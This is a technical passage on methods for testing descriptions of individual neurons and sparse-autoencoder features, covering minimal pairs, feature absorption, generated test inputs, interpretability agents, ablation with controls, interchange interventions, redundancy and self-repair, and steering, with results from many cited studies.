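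A language model asked to write test inputs tends to give typical ones. Twenty ordinary sentences about days of the week may all use the days in similar ways, so a neuron that depends on the surrounding words could pass on all of them or none. Asking the model to vary the day's position in the sentence, the register and the sentence type makes the test harder to pass by luck.

### Near misses and minimal pairs

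A near miss is an input that fits the description in every respect but one, like the 1987 crates in the test of the years neuron. It is more informative when compared with an otherwise identical input that does fit. Linguists call two sentences that differ in a single respect a minimal pair. If the neuron fires on only one of them, the difference between them determines whether it fires, at least in that context.

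Huang and colleagues built such pairs for a neuron with the description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They replaced each adjective with its opposite, changing a pandemic's "negligible" impact on the economy to a "drastic" one. The neuron activated about as strongly on the opposites as on the original words. A better description would therefore refer to the size of a change, whether large or small.

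The researchers then read 100 descriptions of neurons that also fired on inputs the description didn't cover. At least six of these cases involved opposites. For example, a neuron described as responding to "below" also fired on "above". But most of the uncovered inputs had no clear relation to the description, although they often formed a coherent group of their own. The researchers found these because they had also searched a corpus for whatever made the neuron fire, and nobody would have found them by thinking of near misses.

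Minimal pairs can help with the neuron from the beginning, whose top six examples were all sentences about court rulings. Consider two pairs:

- "The court published its ruling" and "The court published its verdict"
- "Abroad, the ruling family" and "Abroad, the royal family"

If the neuron fires on both "ruling" and "verdict" in the first pair and on nothing in the second, the results support "law". If it fires on "ruling" in both pairs and stays silent on the replacements, they support "the word 'ruling'". If it fires only on the court's ruling, it needs both the word and the legal setting, and neither description is right. A single replacement is not enough, because "verdict" differs from "ruling" in frequency and spelling as well as meaning, so the tester should repeat the comparison with "judgment", "decision" and other words.

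The same method works for images if a program can edit them. *LINE* (2026), which presents a method for automatically describing neurons in image networks, uses an image-editing model to remove the described object from a picture. When the model removed a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another, the activations of the neurons with those labels fell to near zero. This is good evidence that something about the object made the neuron fire. It doesn't show that the label has the right breadth, because a neuron that fires for any kind of mountain would also stop firing when the volcano disappeared. Testing the breadth would require replacing the volcano with an ordinary mountain.

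### Features with gaps

Some exceptions in SAE features follow no obvious rule, so a tester would not find them by trying near misses or changing the topic. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined features in the language model Gemma 2 2B that appear to detect the first letter of a word. Feature 6510 in one SAE fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085 fires on "short" and its variants instead.

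The cause is the penalty that keeps most features inactive during training. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about the word "short", and suppose that both have length 1 and are at right angles. The model's activations on "short" are then s + t. The SAE can rebuild this sum in two ways:

s + t = 1 × s + 1 × t

s + t = √2 × (s + t)/√2

Both lines are exact, but the first uses two features, each with an activation of 1, and the second uses one feature with an activation of √2. If the penalty is the total activation, it is 2 for the first line and about 1.41 for the second, so training favours the second. (If the penalty counts active features, it is 2 for the first and 1 for the second.) The "short" feature now carries the information about the letter, so the "starts with S" feature has to stay off, or it would add s a second time. Chanin and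 colleagues call this feature absorption.

They reproduced it in a toy model with four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four when the concepts occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the feature for the broader concept stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present.

The real features matched this account. Feature 1085 contains about a fifth as much of the letter direction as feature 6510, but on "short" it is about five times as active as 6510 usually is, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting 1085 to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". That effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the letter direction from the feature.

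Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly activates in its place. The evidence comes from first letters, where it is easy to check which words fit. A tester with a description like this should try every common word it covers, since the gaps fall on individual words and a small sample will miss most of them.

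This penalty does not apply to ordinary neurons, so absorption gives no reason to expect the same gaps in them. If a neuron described as "starts with S" does not activate on "short", the description is wrong.

When a feature doesn't activate on an input that fits its description, the description may be too broad, or the feature may miss some inputs of the kind it represents. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, distinguish these cases by testing features without using descriptions. They show a language model 15 short passages that activate the feature and ask it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. When they added automatic descriptions to the request in early trials, the new passages activated the features less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

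They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

Low sensitivity might only mean that the language model wrote poor imitations. To check, people compared new passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where the new passages came from. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 imitations that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave the same rating to 83 per cent of genuine activating passages. Judging by these ratings, poor imitation doesn't seem to explain most of the failures.

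These figures exclude features that were rare or that stopped firing when Tian and colleagues shortened the passages. Such features made up 79 per cent of the total in the widest SAEs, and they may have more or fewer gaps than the rest. The researchers suggest applying the method to neurons with a firing threshold, which would show whether any description based on a neuron's top examples could predict its firing on similar text.

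### Generated images

A program can write inputs from a description, run them and reject the description if the neuron stays quiet. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, built such a system for image networks. It has three stages:

1. It selects neurons that respond much more strongly to some images than to most, and takes the 20 images with the highest activations for each.
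2. It crops each image to the region that activates the neuron, groups similar crops and picks two concepts from a fixed list for each group.
3. It gives each concept to an image generator and measures the activation rate, which is the share of generated images whose activation exceeds the neuron's top 1 per cent on real photographs.

The system tested the concepts "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" on one neuron in the network ResNet-18. The neuron's activation exceeded the threshold for 98 per cent of the images of the first concept and 26 per cent of the images of the second, so the system kept the first and rejected the second. The rejected concept is still relevant, because only 1 per cent of real photographs exceed the threshold. Small round beards may share a texture with curly coats.

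The system's descriptions of ResNet-50 neurons had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this difference may arise because the procedure discards concepts with below-average activation rates and then recalculates the average from the rest. If the two concepts above were the only ones, the average would rise from 0.62 to 0.98 without any change in the neuron or the wording. With the selection and grouping stages but no verification, the system reached 73 per cent. That is probably a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect's 58, although it still leaves out neurons without a clear preference.

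The results also depend on the image generator. On a network trained on satellite photographs, the rate fell to 75 per cent, and the generated pictures looked quite unlike real aerial views. If a neuron does not activate on a poor picture of a wheat field, that does not contradict the description "wheat field".

Ji and colleagues test only whether images that fit the description make the neuron fire. If a neuron fires on all animals, the description "dog" will have an activation rate near 100 per cent even though it is too narrow. To catch this error, they would also need to look for images that make the neuron fire but don't fit the description.

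Neuroscientists have done this with living neurons. Some cells in the visual cortex of monkeys, called face neurons, respond more to faces than to other objects. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used an algorithm that altered synthetic images step by step to make these cells fire more. The resulting images excited the cells strongly, but people judged them clearly different from real faces. The description "face" fits the natural pictures that excite these cells, but the cells appear to respond to visual features that faces usually have. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used generated images to test verbal descriptions of monkey visual neurons, including descriptions of what should suppress a neuron. A description of this kind also fails if images of those things don't produce some of the neuron's lowest responses.

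Whether a strange synthetic image counts against a description depends on the stated range of inputs. An image that activates the neuron but shows no face refutes "fires only on faces" if the description covers all possible images, but not if it covers only natural photographs.

### Agents that choose their own inputs

A human tester usually chooses inputs along the way, because each result suggests what to try next. Language model agents can do the same, choosing inputs, reading the activations and revising the description. Nobody has a set of correct descriptions of real neurons to check the agents' answers against. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests agents on more than 2,000 purpose-built functions, which the agents can run but whose definitions they cannot see. Some functions do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others imitate a neuron by returning a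 number between 0 and 1 for how closely a word relates to a hidden concept.

One hidden concept was road transport. The agent, which used GPT-4, started with "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" gave a high value. It then tried other vehicles: "bus" gave 0.98 and "motorcycle" 0.95, while "boat", "airplane" and "helicopter" gave almost nothing. The agent concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles, even though it had also tried "train", which gave only 0.13 and so contradicted that description.

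GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested, but it failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. The table shows its scores on two kinds of function when it chose all its inputs, when it only read ten examples from the researchers, and when it started from those examples and then ran its own tests. The score is how often a separate model, given the description, picked the right item out of three, so guessing would score about 0.33.

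| Function | Own inputs only | Supplied examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relates words to a hidden concept | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Maps one thing to another, such as a country to its capital | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The agent was poor at discovering a concept by choosing its own inputs. It tended to begin with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders or to *The New York Times*. Further tests helped more with the second kind of function, some of which had a built-in exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in Asia. For a real neuron, the agent can start from top-activating examples and then choose its own inputs to test the limits of the description.

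Schwettmann and colleagues also found that the agents often identified a function's general behaviour but missed small exceptions. This is a serious weakness in a search for counterexamples, because the search is meant to find such exceptions.

Some later agents do more than choose inputs. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HYVE, an agent that writes and runs its own code. For each component of a network, HYVE records some observations, proposes a hypothesis, states what result would refute it, and then changes the component's activation to test it. If the hypothesis fails, HYVE tries again, up to a maximum of three attempts.

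The researchers tested HYVE on 84 small networks trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. The components it described were attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) and whole layers of neurons, so the results apply only indirectly to single neurons. With the best of four language models, HYVE identified the network's overall task 83 per cent of the time. Its descriptions of single components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

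The models were better at proposing hypotheses than at planning tests for them. On a sample of 17 components, people rated how well the hypotheses followed from the observations, and the three strongest models averaged 1.94 out of 2. The plans for testing those hypotheses scored between 1.24 and 1.71. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which designed weaker tests. One flawed plan was for a component that supposedly combined information from earlier words, but it included no test of whether the component did this.

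Khan and colleagues gave HYVE ten components that a real language model, Llama-3-8B, uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of them correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Gemini often mistook a signal that accompanied the right answer for one that produced it. The researchers chose a circuit published after the models' reported training cutoffs, because an agent might otherwise repeat the published explanation from its training data instead of testing the components.

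They also gave 31 of the small networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, without HYVE's fixed sequence of steps. It changed a component's activation in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. It identified the overall task about 77 per cent of the time, as often as HYVE did with the same language model, so a reader could not tell from its accuracy that it had skipped the activation test in about half the cases.

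## Ablating the neuron and swapping its activation

Setting a neuron's outgoing weights to zero disconnects it from all later layers but doesn't change its activations, because it still receives the same inputs. Every description of the neuron keeps the same scores and counterexamples, even though the neuron can no longer affect the output. Tests that only compare a description with activations can't detect this. Huang and colleagues take up Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov's distinction between encoding information and using it, since a network can do the first without the second. A "years" neuron encodes whether the text contains a year if somebody can read this from its activation. The network uses that information only if a different activation would change the output.

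To find out whether a neuron's activation affects the output, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the result. An ablation replaces the activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. An interchange intervention replaces it with the neuron's activation on a second input, chosen so that the explanation predicts a particular new output.

### Which outputs to measure

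An early set of ablations seemed to show that neurons with clear preferences are unimportant. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit in an image classifier prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. The researchers then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's error rose. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to this increase (rank correlation 0.095). In a network for small photographs, zeroing more selective units tended to raise the error less (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

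Overall error is a poor measure of a unit's importance when the unit matters for only a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognizes 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, which agrees with the earlier result, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

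Zhou and colleagues removed each unit and looked for the worst-affected class, which they would find whatever the unit did. They report that the damaged classes matched what the units responded to, which chance wouldn't explain, but a stricter test would require naming the classes in advance.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) by using one set of images to choose which units to remove and another to measure the loss of accuracy. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with a balanced accuracy of 81.4 per cent. Removing four of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer reduced this to 64.0, and removing 20 reduced it to 53.5, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy over all scenes barely changed, from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. When the researchers instead kept those 20 units and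 removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7 per cent.

The four units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The experiment is good evidence that the network relies on them to recognize ski resorts. It is weaker evidence for the labels, because Bau and colleagues chose the units for their effect on ski resorts and read the labels afterwards. To test the label "snow", a researcher would choose the unit by its label, predict that accuracy will fall on glaciers but not on deserts, and then remove the unit.

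Bau and colleagues removed 20 units associated with trees from a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree pixels disappeared. Other objects stayed, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

A prediction should also specify whether performance will rise or fall. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), removing neurons selective for agents, the people or things that perform an action, lowered the overall score for identifying semantic roles from 2.2 to 1.2 per cent in the smallest of four models. In the largest, it raised the score from 5.4 to 11.2 per cent. The paper attributes the rise to interference between roles. That may be correct, but if the hypothesis allows both a rise and a fall, neither result can count against it. The figures also come from single training runs.

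### Controls

An ablation test of a description has four steps:

1. Write down which outputs should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same.
2. Choose the replacement value.
3. Choose control neurons from the same layer that are similar to the neuron but have a different description.
4. Replace the activation on inputs that fit the description and on inputs that don't, then repeat the test on the fitting inputs with the controls.

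The following numbers are invented. A researcher removes a neuron and measures the probability that the model assigns to the correct next word. Before the removal, this probability averages 0.60 on inputs that fit the explanation and 0.50 on others. The table shows three possible results.

| Test | Before | After: specific role | After: neuron matters everywhere | After: any removal does damage |
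|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron removed, fitting inputs | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Neuron removed, other inputs | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Controls removed, fitting inputs | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

In all three cases, removing the neuron worsens performance by 0.25 on inputs that fit the description. In the first case, removing it worsens performance by only 0.01 on other inputs, and removing the controls also has an effect of 0.01, so about 0.24 of the drop is specific to this neuron and these inputs. In the second, the network depends on the neuron for nearly everything, and the description omits most of its role. In the third, the removal method is so disruptive that the result provides no evidence about this neuron.

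The comparison on the other inputs can be too easy to pass, because if the neuron's activation is already zero there, setting it to zero changes nothing. The researcher should also check outputs that should stay the same on the fitting inputs. For example, after "The bridge opened in 1932", removing a years neuron might affect a later mention of the date, but it shouldn't affect whether the model can finish the word "engineer".

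Random neurons make weak controls because most are nearly inactive on any one input, so removing them does little. A better control fires about as strongly as the neuron being tested on the same inputs and has outgoing weights of about the same size. Zhou and colleagues found that the size of a unit's weights helps to predict how much damage removing it does.

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 5,228 neurons linked to grammar, or 1.1 per cent of a language model's total, changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2 per cent of the time. Disabling an equal number of random neurons in each layer changed it about 3.6 per cent of the time. Some of that difference may arise because the grammar neurons were active and most of the random ones were not.

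*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) also compares inputs that fit the explanation with inputs that don't. The researchers set the neurons for one culture to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose most on text from that culture and little on text from others, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removing face-selective units from an image network impaired recognition differently from removing scene-selective ones. General damage would have affected the same images whichever group was removed.

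### Choosing the replacement value

Setting a neuron's activation to zero seems the natural way to remove it, and for many single neurons this is a fairly mild change. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on 0.2 per cent of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.016, so replacing its activation with zero or with the mean has nearly the same effect, and both values are close to its usual state. Even so, the change may produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. For example, if several neurons always fire together on years, zeroing one of them leaves the others firing without it.

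Other neurons have no such resting value. If a neuron's activation is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, its mean is 5, a value it never takes.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for testing explanations of networks, gives three objections to zero and mean replacement. Two of them are that these replacements put the network into states outside its normal range for no principled reason, and that the effect on performance can then be arbitrary. For example, a model that predicts numbers might give larger answers when one part is set to its mean. If the model usually guesses too high on the test data, mean replacement makes it worse, and the part looks important. If the model usually guesses too low, the same replacement makes it better. In either case, the part may have no real role on these data.

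The last objection is that setting a neuron to a constant can hide its role. Suppose a network has three parts and was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts so that the network learns to cope without them. It normally uses parts 1 and 2, but when part 2 is at zero it uses part 3 in place of part 2 and does almost as well. Setting part 2 to zero therefore suggests that it does nothing. Giving part 2 the value it takes on another input doesn't trigger the backup, so performance falls, which shows that the network was using part 2.

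For these reasons, Chan and colleagues prefer resampling, which replaces the activation with its value on a randomly chosen input from the same dataset. The new value is one the neuron really takes, although it can still be inconsistent with the activations around it. Results also vary with the input chosen, so a researcher should average over several inputs.

Resampling can do more damage than other replacement methods. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, which normally predicts the next token correctly 60.1 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 49.7 per cent with mean values, 48.0 with zeros and 51.3 with each neuron's most common value. With resampled values it fell to between 17.9 and 27.0 per cent. But the resampled values came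 from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, which are much further from normal inputs than the inputs Chan and colleagues recommend. In an image network, however, Morcos and colleagues found that mean values did more damage than zeros.

The right replacement value depends on the claim being tested. Resampling is a stricter test of the claim that a neuron doesn't matter in a given context, because it inserts misleading information as well as removing the original. To test whether the network needs a neuron for one task, the researcher can try both zeroing and resampling its activation. If both damage only the outputs that the explanation predicted, the damage probably isn't a side effect of the replacement value.

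### Swapping in a value from another input

An ablation can show that a network gets worse without a neuron, but not which piece of information it has lost. An interchange intervention tests this by predicting a specific new answer. Huang and colleagues use the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y can be any year:

1. Run the network on the source input, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
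2. Run it on the base input, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check the next word. If this neuron supplies the year that the network uses, the answer should be 2001 instead of 2024.

Let M(b) be the network's answer on base input b, M(s) its answer on source input s, and a(s) the neuron's activation on s. The claim is that for every pair of inputs

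M(b, with a set to a(s)) = M(s)

If the network outputs "banana" or still outputs 2024, the claim fails for that pair. Damage to the network alone would almost never produce 2001, so this test can omit some of the controls that an ablation needs.

Huang and colleagues applied the test to the descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 descriptions, or 27 per cent of the total, and wrote two tasks for each concept. The table gives one of the two.

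| Concept | Share of descriptions | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles ( | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also | played |
| Locations | 4% | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa |
| Names of people | 1% | Alice didn't come because | she |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is | Thursday |
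| Plural endings | 0.1% | We saw the trees, which | were |

Each task used at least 30 words or phrases that GPT-2 XL handled correctly, combined into 256 pairs of base and source inputs. In the first half of the network, the researchers swapped activations at the word that expressed the concept, and in the second half, at the last token of the prompt. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network gave the predicted answer.

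They swapped groups of neurons as well as single ones, because a concept may be spread over many. To form a group, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept and took the top K per cent, for K from 1 to 100. They compared these groups with two baselines of the same size, one made up of random neurons and the other of the neurons that fired most on words for the concept and least on other words.

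On most tasks, the neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as random ones. The neurons chosen this way for numbers did better than random ones but far worse than those chosen by correlation. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, but that is still about 1,280 neurons. In middle and later layers, swaps changed the answer only when they covered several consecutive layers. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

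The correlation baseline's success shows that the tasks could detect the right neurons. The descriptions were therefore a poor guide to where GPT-2 XL keeps the information it uses. The baseline had an advantage, though, because the researchers chose its neurons using the test inputs. The ranking by description also runs out of suitable neurons quickly. Only 0.1 per cent of descriptions concern plural endings, so in an average layer, most neurons in even the top 1 per cent would have other descriptions.

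Passing the test also requires more than many descriptions claim. Both inputs in a pair fit the concept, so a neuron passes only if its activation encodes which year or verb the text contains. If a neuron fires equally on every year, swapping its activations on 2000 and 2023 can't change anything. "Years" would still be a correct description, and the network might still use the neuron to recognize that the text contains a year. One could test that weaker claim by taking the source activation from a prompt without a year, such as one with "college" in place of Y, and checking whether the network becomes less likely to answer with a year.

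### Why removing a neuron may change nothing

If an ablation has no effect, the explanation may be false, but other neurons may also share the role. Shilov and colleagues found a clear case in Llama-3.1-8B. Six neurons in six different layers raise the probability of words that start with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the effect of removing them with the KL divergence between the normal and the altered predictions:

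D = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the normal probability of each possible next token and q is its probability after the intervention. D is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was certain of one token, a D of 0.05 means its probability fell to about 95 per cent, and a D of 5 means it fell below 1 per cent.

On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons gave a median D of 4.99. For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's first choice changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. In a second test, on 100 prompts, the researchers set nearly all the other neurons in the six layers to zero and then removed every possible subset of the six.

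| Removed from the group of six | Average D |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one neuron | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Neuron 11888 in layer 14 and neuron 3846 in layer 5 | 0.65 |
| Those two and neuron 14182 in layer 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 has a strong effect by itself, since D was 0.68 instead of 4.56 when it was the only one of the six left. Removing these neurons one at a time would still have suggested that none of them matters. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Other groups have less redundancy. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised D from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron may be less critical in the intact network, because the other neurons in those layers were already at zero.

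Later layers can also compensate for an ablated component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They measured the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the model's preferred next word. In the middle layers, later changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than usual, and sometimes late layers of neurons that normally lower the preferred word's logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of this compensation. McGrath and colleagues caution against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

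Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the total change in the right word's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before.

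Part of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before the final step, a language model divides its running total by a number S that measures the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

In an invented case, the logit is 15, ΔDE is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that such changes in scale offset 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. Some of the remaining repair comes from a few neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less when the head is ablated.

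Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers also counteract one another without any intervention. In five of seven families of open models, layers partly reverse the output of the layer just before them. When the researchers cancelled a layer's output, the next layer's output shifted to restore part of it, most strongly in early layers. All three studies of compensation intervened on attention heads or whole layers, so they don't show how much a network compensates for the loss of a single neuron.

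### Separating the possible causes

Before looking for hidden redundancy, a researcher should check that the neuron was active on the test inputs and that the test can detect an effect. The researcher can check the test by removing a component with a known role in the same task.

To test whether a neuron shares its role with others, the researcher can find neurons that fire on the same inputs and push the output in the same direction, then remove them with and without the neuron in question. In the "an" group, removing neuron 3846 alone gave a D of at most 0.07, but removing neuron 11888 as well raised it to 0.65. If also removing the neuron in question never makes a difference, a shared role is a less likely explanation.

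To test for compensation, the researcher can replace the neuron's activation while holding all later layers at the values they had in the normal run. The later layers then can't respond, so any change in the output is the neuron's direct effect. A clear direct effect with little total effect suggests compensation. A small direct effect doesn't show that the network can do without the neuron, because the neuron may work through later neurons. For this case, Rushing and Nanda suggest path patching, which changes what selected later components receive and leaves the rest unchanged. They also recommend keeping S fixed and not replacing the activation with zero.

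If these tests find nothing, the researcher can remove the neuron on a wide range of inputs and see which outputs change most. If a neuron described as "raises the probability of legal terms" reliably changes the probability of "John" but not of legal terms, that description is false. If removing the neuron doesn't change the output on any input, the network may not use it, though "fires on text about law" could still accurately describe when it fires.

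## Steering the neuron

Steering sets a neuron's activation to a chosen value, often on text where the neuron would normally be inactive, to see how this changes the network's output. For example, if a neuron raises the probability of legal terms, activating it while the model writes a recipe should bring legal terms into the recipe. Ablation instead removes the neuron's activation to see what the network loses.

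### Choosing a value and controls

Let x be the model's running total, a the neuron's activation and d the fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the total, scaled by a. To steer the neuron to a value v, a researcher changes the total to

x′ = x + (v − a)d

at one token or at every token, and lets the model continue writing. Researchers call this clamping. The same formula works for an SAE feature, with d as the feature's direction. Some researchers instead add a constant to the activation, which keeps its variation from token to token.

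The researcher should first record the neuron's activations on ordinary text, because a clamped value is hard to interpret without knowing the neuron's normal range. Suppose a ReLU neuron is at 0 on most tokens, at about 3 when it fires and never above 8. Clamping it to 3 or 8 keeps it within that range, while 80 and −8 are values it never takes on its own. An effect that appears at 3 and grows steadily towards 8 is evidence about what the neuron normally does. If the effect appears only at 80, it may just be the result of one neuron's output outweighing everything else in the residual stream.

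The same steering value can also have a weak effect on one neuron and a strong effect on another. Paulo and colleagues therefore define an intervention's strength by its effect, as the average KL divergence between the model's normal and steered predictions. For each feature, a program searches for the value that produces the chosen divergence to within 10 per cent. They point out that comparing interventions of unequal strength would be misleading, because a strong enough intervention makes any feature look interpretable by forcing the model to produce the same few words every time.

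Steering also needs a control for the push itself. The simplest is a random direction of the same length as d, multiplied by the same v − a. If these random pushes add as many legal terms to the recipe as steering the neuron does, the neuron has no special connection with those terms. A random direction may disturb the model less than a real neuron's direction does, so it is worth adding controls with the same KL divergence as well as the same length.

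A judge who expects legal language will read it into ambiguous phrases, so the judge should receive the steered, unsteered and control texts in random order, without knowing which is which. In an invented example, a blind judge finds legal language in 4 of 100 unsteered recipes, 5 of 100 with a random push, 11 of 100 with the neuron at 3 and 26 of 100 with it at 8. That would be good evidence for the claimed effect. If the random push also gave 26, the results would not support that claim.

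### When inputs and effects differ

A description of what makes a neuron fire may not help predict these results. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal to later layers that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The description "fires on full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases and would get the same simulation score.

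Steering could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would force the neuron on mid-sentence, after "The dog chased the", and check whether capitalized words become more likely. To test whether the neuron counts sentences, they would ask the model for exactly five sentences, force the neuron on a few extra times, and see whether the model stops early.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a description should cover both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. One feature they studied fires mainly on sentences about business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither fact would lead a reader to the other, but together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

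Each description gets two scores. For the input score, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. Each sentence is scored by its highest token activation, and the description passes if the average is higher for the first five. The input score is the share of descriptions that pass. This test is lenient, since a description that is much too broad can pass if one of its five sentences activates the feature strongly.

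For the output score, the researchers steer the model while it continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens each. They use four clamping values per prompt, which gives 12 texts. To control for the effects of steering itself, they produce two more sets of 12 by steering two random features. A language model then reads the description and picks the set that fits it best, without being told which set is the right one. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

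Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual descriptions, based on top-activating examples, with two kinds based on outputs. The first applies the model's final step, which turns the running total into a score for every token, directly to the feature's direction:

w = W · LayerNorm(d)

W is the matrix that produces the token scores, and LayerNorm is the rescaling applied just before it. An explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens in w and writes a description. Computing these scores takes a single multiplication but ignores what later layers do with the feature. The second method amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

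The table shows the results for 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Basis of the description | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| The same, keeping the description with the best simulation score | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Token scores computed from the neuron's direction | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Token scores that change under steering | 74.0% | 43.8% |
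| Three descriptions joined together (first, third and fourth rows) | 84.9% | 44.6% |

With the ordinary descriptions, the judge was barely better than guessing at identifying what the neurons do to the model's text, given the margin of error of 1.9 points. The second row uses Transluce's descriptions, and choosing them by simulation score helped much more with inputs than with outputs. The judge did better with the output-based descriptions but still chose the wrong set more than half of the time. One reason for these poor results may be that a single neuron changes the running total only slightly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that such gradual changes make neuron layers harder to steer.

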